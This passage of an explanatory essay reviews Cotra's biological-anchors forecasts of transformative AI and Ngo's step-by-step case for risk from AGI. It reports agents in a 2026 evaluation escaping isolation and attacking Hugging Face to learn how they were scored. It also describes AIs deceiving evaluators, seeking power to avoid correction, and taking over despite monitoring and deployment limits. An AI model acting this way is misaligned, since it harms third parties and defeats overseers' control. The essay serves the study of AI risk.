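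To estimate evolution's compute, Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with a nervous system like a nematode's that performs 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP. She thought training would probably take less compute. By this estimate, AlphaStar's training run was equivalent to under a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons.

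### From a training cost to a year

The short-horizon anchor shows how Cotra turned a compute requirement into a date. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the anchor's requirement of 10^31 FLOP every three years from 2020. A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and twice as much every two and a half years after that. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that amount would double every two years.

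| Year | FLOP needed | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.1 × 10^30 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 9.9 × 10^29 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | 3.1 × 10^29 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^29 |
| 2036 | 2.5 × 10^29 | $45 billion | 8.4 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^29 |

The training becomes affordable between 2035 and 2036. Cotra also made each trend flatten as it approached a limit, such as a budget of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which makes the date somewhat later.

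Together, the three trends narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that rate, needing a thousand times more compute for training delays the result by only about eight years, as long as no trend has reached its limit. The forecast therefore depends less on the choice of anchor, and more on the growth rates, than one might expect from the huge numbers.

The model's median, with all the anchors weighted, was 2052. Cotra thought transformative AI might arrive later than the computation for it, because of a shortage of suitable data or new regulation, for example, or earlier, by some cheaper route. She guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out at the median, which she rounded to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022), which quotes the report's final part, gives her best guesses as an 18% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100. Cotra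 thought anything from 2% to 45% was defensible for 2036, and that the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2090.

Later accounts differ slightly because some give the model's raw output. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives a 50% chance by 2052, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Cotra's 2022 post gives her earlier figure for 2036 as roughly 15%.

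### Shah's version

Shah devoted all of issue #121 to the report. He put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and adopted the result, with small changes, as his forecast. His median was about 2055. He noted that quantitative models rarely persuaded him this much.

Two of his changes made the forecast earlier or left it about the same. He dropped the genome anchor because he saw no reason for ordinary scaling trends to hold for such an unusual design. He also put 30% weight on short horizons, 40% on medium ones and only 10% on long ones. He argued that even if a scientist working 40-hour weeks produced just one useful example a year, that example would take 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds. That is near the bottom of the long range, and he considered it a large overestimate.

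His other changes made his estimate later. He doubted that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, because the whole project might then cost $10 billion, or about 40% of Google's yearly research budget. He also expected developers to lose time making the model aligned and reliable enough to sell, and perhaps dealing with a public backlash. If that had been his only disagreement, his median would have been 2055 or 2060.

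Cotra had been more cautious about the numbers than some of her readers. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she warned that many inputs were still in flux and asked people not to share the main graphs in isolation. One commenter there compared the framework to a climate model and thought all discussion of timelines should start from it. The commenter also expected training to cost substantially less, and its cost to fall faster, than Cotra did.

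### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI long before the newsletter began, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He thought people could often foresee that a technology would come, but could almost never give the date until it was about two years away. He also expected researchers to discover new methods long before anyone could afford the brute-force route. He therefore thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he kept this separate from his claim that her method revealed very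 little about dates.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model, and had treated the answer as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. She had not claimed that they would build it this way.

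Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out, but still found it useful. He argued that if an inefficient route to transformative AI will probably become affordable this century, a better route can only bring the date forward. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he had already conceded that the method was less trustworthy than models of climate or of the spread of COVID-19, but called it the best available. His forecast, which also drew on other work, gave transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

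This answers a good part of Yudkowsky's objection, since new methods would make Cotra's dates too late without making the bound wrong. But the bound is looser than it looks. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, the evolution anchor alone does not reach a 50% probability until about 2090, and it stays at that level through 2100. The anchor also counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which could add many powers of ten. Jennifer Lin added in a 2022 external review that repeating evolution on a computer requires a set of possible designs that includes a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set.

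### Which estimates were wrong

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 35%. One reason was that she now set a lower bar for transformative AI, which models could meet by automating AI research and so speeding up later progress. She also thought it less likely that training would need long horizons to produce efficient learners. And deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years without any major failure.

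Forecasters outside the field disagreed with Cotra in the opposite direction on at least one input. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that experienced forecasters with good track records, taking part in a 2022 tournament, differed substantially from her on hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Even their fastest forecast for falling hardware prices was only close to hers.

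Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, came closer when he adjusted the model in 2022 and got a median of 2036 for when the computation would be available. He expected faster progress in algorithms, and he criticized Cotra for entering her growth rates as single numbers, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

The best assessment since then is Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so Shah's doubts about a $1 billion training run were mostly misplaced. She did not account for companies training their models for longer. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually about tripled each year.

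The algorithm estimate rested largely on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier, had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a simple benchmark than on anything transformative. A threefold annual gain is much faster, equivalent to a halving about every eight months. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while the most advanced models still had plenty. Cotra had written that she spent less time on the algorithm estimate than on any other part of the model.

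Effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with algorithmic efficiency, has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Alexander attributes to the earlier models. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, six years at that rate gives about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is already above the lifetime anchor. If the rate continued, effective computation would pass the short-horizon anchor in about two more years and the medium-horizon anchor in about five. Crox put the new figures into a later version of Cotra's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030.

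This is a better result for Cotra's method than Yudkowsky expected, since progress has mostly followed measurable trends and no completely new approach has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky was still right that her dates were too late. Alexander also gives some credit to the blogger nostalgebraist, who had argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two poorly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist had mainly meant the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithms only briefly.

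### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts are decades earlier than Cotra's original one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress a great deal. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An AI that could replace the best researchers is close to one of Cotra's examples of a transformative model, an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of research.

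These forecasters now rely more on what AI systems can do than on comparisons with the brain. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Another important measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

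METR calls this a time horizon. Cotra's effective horizon is a different quantity, the length of a training example. Alexander treats the two as comparable and concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because models can already do much longer tasks and are not yet transformative. But Cotra had expected that skills learned on short examples might carry over to long tasks, and METR's results are compatible with that.

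They do bear on Shah's example of the scientist who produces one useful result in 2,000 hours. At the current rate, models would reach tasks of that length in the autumn of 2028. That extrapolation applies a trend from largely software tasks, many of them with answers a computer can check, to research whose quality may take a year to judge.

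## The argument for risk from AGI, step by step

In July 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in a 158-minute interview with 80,000 Hours why the usual arguments that AGI is dangerous did not satisfy him. The interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, was the lead item in Alignment Newsletter #108.

Garfinkel concentrated on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's best-known scenarios involve a sudden jump to an extremely powerful system. Garfinkel thought such a jump unlikely, and that people would have a much better chance of correcting problems if capabilities grew gradually. Bostrom also treated a system's intelligence and its goals as separate, whereas Garfinkel expected developers to make progress on both together. Part of the classic case for risk is that many possible AI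 systems would behave destructively. Garfinkel replied that engineers don't choose a design at random, so a large number of destructive designs is weak evidence that anyone will build one.

Garfinkel also had doubts about a newer argument about "mesa-optimization", the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. He thought nobody had worked the argument out properly, and that a system might learn the wrong goals only because it was too simple to represent the right ones. He still called it a moral outrage that the world had spent less on AI safety and governance than on the film *The Boss Baby*. But he wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would tell people doing other valuable work to switch to AI.

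Shah agreed with most of this but noted that Garfinkel often reasoned from current machine learning, while the classic arguments mostly ignored it and held that any superintelligent system must pursue goals. Someone who accepted that claim would reply that if current methods don't produce goals, those methods won't produce superintelligence either. Shah saw the appeal of this reply but was not particularly convinced.

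On 27 September, Søren Elverlin (2020) answered with 80 minutes of video in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*. His main complaint was that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the other classic text, a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. One of the interviewers pointed him to Garfinkel's written versions, and Elverlin conceded that he might have been wrong to set them aside. Even if he was right about the texts, his complaint didn't supply a better argument. Ngo tried to supply one in his sequence, which began the next day.

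### Why Ngo rebuilt the argument

Ngo (2020) planned *AGI safety from first principles* as a summary of what other people had written. He found that the early work had less to do with modern machine learning and that the recent work was brief and scattered, so he wrote about 15,000 words of mostly his own views.

In the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles*, he starts from what he calls the "second species" argument. People control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and develop technology. If AIs become better at both and don't want to obey, humanity could become the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo defends a version with four claims. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he thinks there is a significant chance that:

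1. people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
3. those goals will conflict with what people want;
4. the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. Moderate doubts about each step can therefore leave less than an even chance that all four are true, although 41% would still be alarming.

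### More intelligent than all of humanity

Ngo calls a system superintelligent if it does better than all of humanity could by coordinating without help from other advanced AI. He uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to do a wide range of tasks, not the motivation to do them.

He distinguishes two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task, as they did for StarCraft and Go. In the generalization-based approach, a system learns broad skills and then handles new tasks with little or no extra training. His main example is GPT-3. He regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are partly arbitrary.

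The task-based approach could achieve a lot where data are plentiful, which Ngo thinks might include most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. Training an AI to be a chief executive is harder. The job involves setting strategy, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches, all of which depend on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors and how these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that well enough to train an AI on it. There are also very few chief executives to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning may need billions of steps for much simpler tasks. Ngo therefore expects an AI executive to learn its skills on other tasks and transfer them, as people do, since humans did not evolve by running companies.

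Ngo sees little reason for AIs to stop improving at human level. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and a network can be far larger than a brain. Developers can also easily copy a trained system, and the copies can learn from one another and improve the training of their successors. When Shah posted a draft summary, he said he had struggled to see the point of this part. Ngo explained that people became so capable largely through culture, which the standard arguments overlook, so he expected interactions between AGIs to matter a great deal.

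Ngo's doubts here were fairly mild. He thought general intelligence might depend on some special feature of human evolution, such as a social arms race, but that developers could probably recreate most such features. The researcher Eric Drexler raised a more serious challenge, arguing that the task-based approach could reach superhuman performance on complex work. In that case the world might get most of the benefits of AGI from many specialized systems. Ngo was sceptical, and the success of general-purpose language models has supported his view so far.

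But the chief executive example is still a good test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Running a company is among the most open-ended kinds of work. Other researchers already plan on the assumption that the gap will close. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report with Shah as its first author, considers it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. It proposes using AI to help supervise AI, because people alone may be unable to oversee the most capable systems.

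### What it takes to have a goal

A very intelligent system might only answer questions. The classic reason to expect something more dangerous is instrumental convergence, the subject of #107. Money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to seek them. Ngo points out that this applies only to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from them, and who will pursue those goals even when that leads to extreme outcomes.

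Many earlier writers described goals with expected utility theory, in which an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility. Ngo rejects this as a way to predict what AGIs will do, because practically any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches, and call its exact sequence of movements m*. Define

U(m) = 1 if m = m*, and U(m) = 0 otherwise.

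The robot maximizes U perfectly, but nobody would worry about its ambitions. The theory is informative only when combined with some restriction on which utility functions are likely, which it doesn't provide. Ngo objects similarly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had goals. Dennett's method works for people because observers already know roughly what people want.

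Ngo looks instead at how a system thinks, and lists six traits that each come in degrees. Either a single AI or a group of AIs can have them. The agents in a July 2026 incident are a useful test case. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The last column gives rough inferences from METR's account.

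| Trait | What it means | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Strong: they wanted to know how their own work would be scored |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones | Strong: the attack took many steps |
| Consequentialism | It chooses a plan by the value of the outcome | Fairly strong: they broke in for the information |
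| Scale | It takes account of effects far away and far in the future | Weak: the main aim concerned one evaluation |
| Coherence | It is united behind the plan it judges best | Mixed: about 500 of the 1,200 did not join |
| Flexibility | It adapts the plan as circumstances change | Strong: they found a way around their isolation |

In 2020 it was unclear whether AIs would develop these traits. Ngo argued that they don't come automatically with intelligence and that training has to select for them. He could imagine a language model that answered questions no person could answer and still had none of the six. But he expected planning to help in complex environments, and companies to prefer agents because they are more useful. One reader noticed that Garfinkel had asked for this missing step, a reason anyone would build such a system, though Ngo did not think he had got the idea from Garfinkel.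 The commercial reason has held up well, since companies now sell agents.

The weak score for scale matters more for the argument. Training tasks are short compared with a plan to run the world, so a large-scale goal would have to grow out of a smaller one. Ngo thinks this could happen, because people evolved in small groups and some of them now want to change the whole world. But Ngo objected when a reader brought up Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Solar System into a computer to settle a mathematical question. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but hardly anyone thinks of the goal that way. An AI might likewise treat its goal as applying only in ordinary circumstances, and Ngo was "pretty uncertain" which kind of goal training would produce.

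This is the weakest point in his case. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents attacked another organization in pursuit of a narrow aim, which shows that even a narrow aim can lead AIs to do harm. The break-in is much weaker evidence that AIs will develop aims that extend over decades.

### Why the goals might be wrong

Researchers often split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a reward function that expresses what the designers want, and inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that objective as its goal.

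Ngo prefers to treat the reward function as one of several tools for shaping a system. Another is the training environment, the focus of his earlier sequence. Suppose developers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance to seize more computers during training. It would receive the same rewards whether it had learned to solve problems by thinking about them or by any means available, so the reward function doesn't determine which goal it has. A flawed reward function therefore doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous system, and a good one doesn't guarantee a safe system.

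Shah's summary of the sequence in #122 lists five reasons why alignment could still fail. Good behaviour is hard to identify, a difficulty that later produced flattering chatbots. Human values are complex. Gaining influence may help an AI during training, so training may reward a desire for it. It is hard to create examples that distinguish the intended goal from others that would look the same. Finally, examining a network's inner workings could help but is difficult.

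Ngo says the danger of an AGI seeking influence depends on whether useful subgoals, such as gathering resources, come up during training, and on how complicated they are compared with the intended objective. If resources help in nearly every task, wanting them could be easier to learn than wanting whatever people want. If the training environment has no resources to gather, the pressure to learn that goal would be much weaker.

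The best reply to this argument is Garfinkel's view that capability and good goals will improve together. A developer can't sell an assistant that misunderstands its instructions, and Ngo himself thought AIs trained to obey people would need common sense about what people mean. But an AI can understand what people want without caring about it, as Shah had said about ethics tests in #113. An AI that understands its training may even behave well because it is being trained.

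There is now some direct evidence on that last possibility. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This supports Ngo's worry that behaviour in training may be a poor guide to an AI's goals, because a model that reasons this way could also protect bad goals. It doesn't support the claim that an AI's goals will be bad, since the model's apparent intentions in these cases were good.

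### Who stays in control

Misaligned AIs would not automatically take over. In the control section of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo imagines a modern person dropped into the Stone Age, who knows far more than anyone else there but still probably couldn't take over. He also thinks that people in power usually act when they see their position slipping, and that once the problem is concrete, they may find solutions nobody can foresee now.

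"AGI safety from first principles" describes two kinds of disaster. In the first, which it takes from Paul Christiano, many AIs gradually acquire control of companies and institutions, without any single AI taking over, until people could no longer recover if the AIs all failed at once. In the second, from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, one AI makes technological breakthroughs so quickly that it can seize power alone. Four factors determine which is more likely and whether people can prevent either.

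The first factor is speed. Eventually AIs will do most AI research, and Ngo asks whether raising an AI's intelligence by some amount δ lets it improve its best successor by more or less than δ. Suppose each improvement is r times the one before. If r is 1.2, ten rounds add up to about 26δ and the gains keep growing. If r is 0.8, the total never exceeds 5δ. Nobody has a unit of intelligence for measuring r, and each round also takes time because retraining needs a lot of computation. Ngo was fairly confident that progress would eventually become much faster, partly because human evolution did not seem to take longer and longer to produce each advance. He was much less sure that this would happen before AIs were superintelligent. He noted that many competing teams would be improving their systems gradually and that computing power grows fairly smoothly, both of which make a sudden jump less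 likely.

Transparency, the ability to understand and predict what an AI is doing, would let people stop a dangerous plan before the AI carried it out. AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and change every connection in a network. They can also study weaker versions of a system for signs of deception. But Ngo argued that if the weaker systems that realize they could betray their developers always realize they would fail, there may be no warning until a system expects to succeed.

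Developers can also constrain deployment, for example by running an AI on secure computers and allowing it only approved actions. Ngo thought this would be much safer but was unlikely in a competitive market, where he expected almost everyone to have an AGI assistant on their phone. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated.

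The fourth factor is coordination between companies and governments. Ngo was pessimistic, because countries had failed to deal adequately with climate change, which is better documented and moves more slowly. He thought agreement would be much easier if progress took decades and if weaker AIs misbehaved in ways that would be catastrophic in stronger ones. The second condition is now at least partly met, but forecasts have shifted toward faster progress.

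One reader asked why Ngo expected a contest between people and AIs. People fight one another, and they would probably recruit AIs as allies, remove the AIs' restraints and give them more resources for fear that a rival would do so first. This complicates the argument but doesn't make the situation safer, because an AI might not need to seize power if people were competing to hand it over.

### Shah's opinion and Ngo's restatement

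Shah liked the sequence and called it a good "updated case" for AI risk, focused on systems that become intelligent through training. He would have made somewhat different points, but he thought Ngo's were enough to show that humanity has work to do to ensure its AI systems are aligned. That conclusion is weaker than saying that catastrophe is likely, and easier to defend, because work on alignment can be worthwhile even if several of the four claims remain uncertain.

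Ngo (2022) made the case again in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. He now thought earlier versions, including his own, had relied mainly on abstract principles, and he set out to describe how realistic training could go wrong. He was also more pessimistic than in 2020, when he had argued for a significant chance of misaligned goals. In August 2022 he wrote that AGIs would "likely" pursue them.

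Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined him for later versions, which say more cautiously that AGIs "could" learn such goals. Their argument has three steps. First, an AI that understands how people evaluate it learns to deceive them for higher reward. Second, it forms goals of its own that carry over to situations unlike its training. Third, it seeks power, because power helps with those goals and because appearing aligned helps it avoid correction.

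This version is easier to test because each step describes something researchers could look for in existing models. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training is close to the understanding that the first step requires, although Apollo's finding involved no attempt to deceive for reward. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo acknowledged that evidence about AGIs is hard to get before anyone has built one, but he thought people had to prepare for the risks anyway.

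### Danger without a rogue AI

All of these versions depend on AIs having the wrong goals. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger is instead the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. He considers it a mistake to dismiss the whole risk, as many people do, because a rogue AI seems implausible.

Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and made enough sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian he cites. An aligned AI might refuse to help, but someone could build another without that restraint or remove it from an existing one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred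 dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

Nielsen therefore worries that alignment research could make matters worse by speeding up the development of capable systems while leaving the world just as exposed to dangerous technologies. His argument also depends on an uncertain premise, that there is some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity and against which there is no adequate defence. As he says, nobody yet knows of one. But if such a technology exists, the risk would remain even if Ngo's claim about misaligned goals were false.

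Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will adapt, for instance by controlling the equipment that makes DNA and screening what people order. He expects this to work for a while and then fail if capabilities improve too quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more hopeful about the pace, because they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

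If they are right about the pace, people will have more time for the coordination that Ngo thought difficult. Slow adoption protects best against the gradual loss of control that Christiano described, because organizations would have to hand work over to AI systems before losing control. It offers less protection against a small group with a dangerous tool, or against agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, whose attack did not depend on anyone adopting them.
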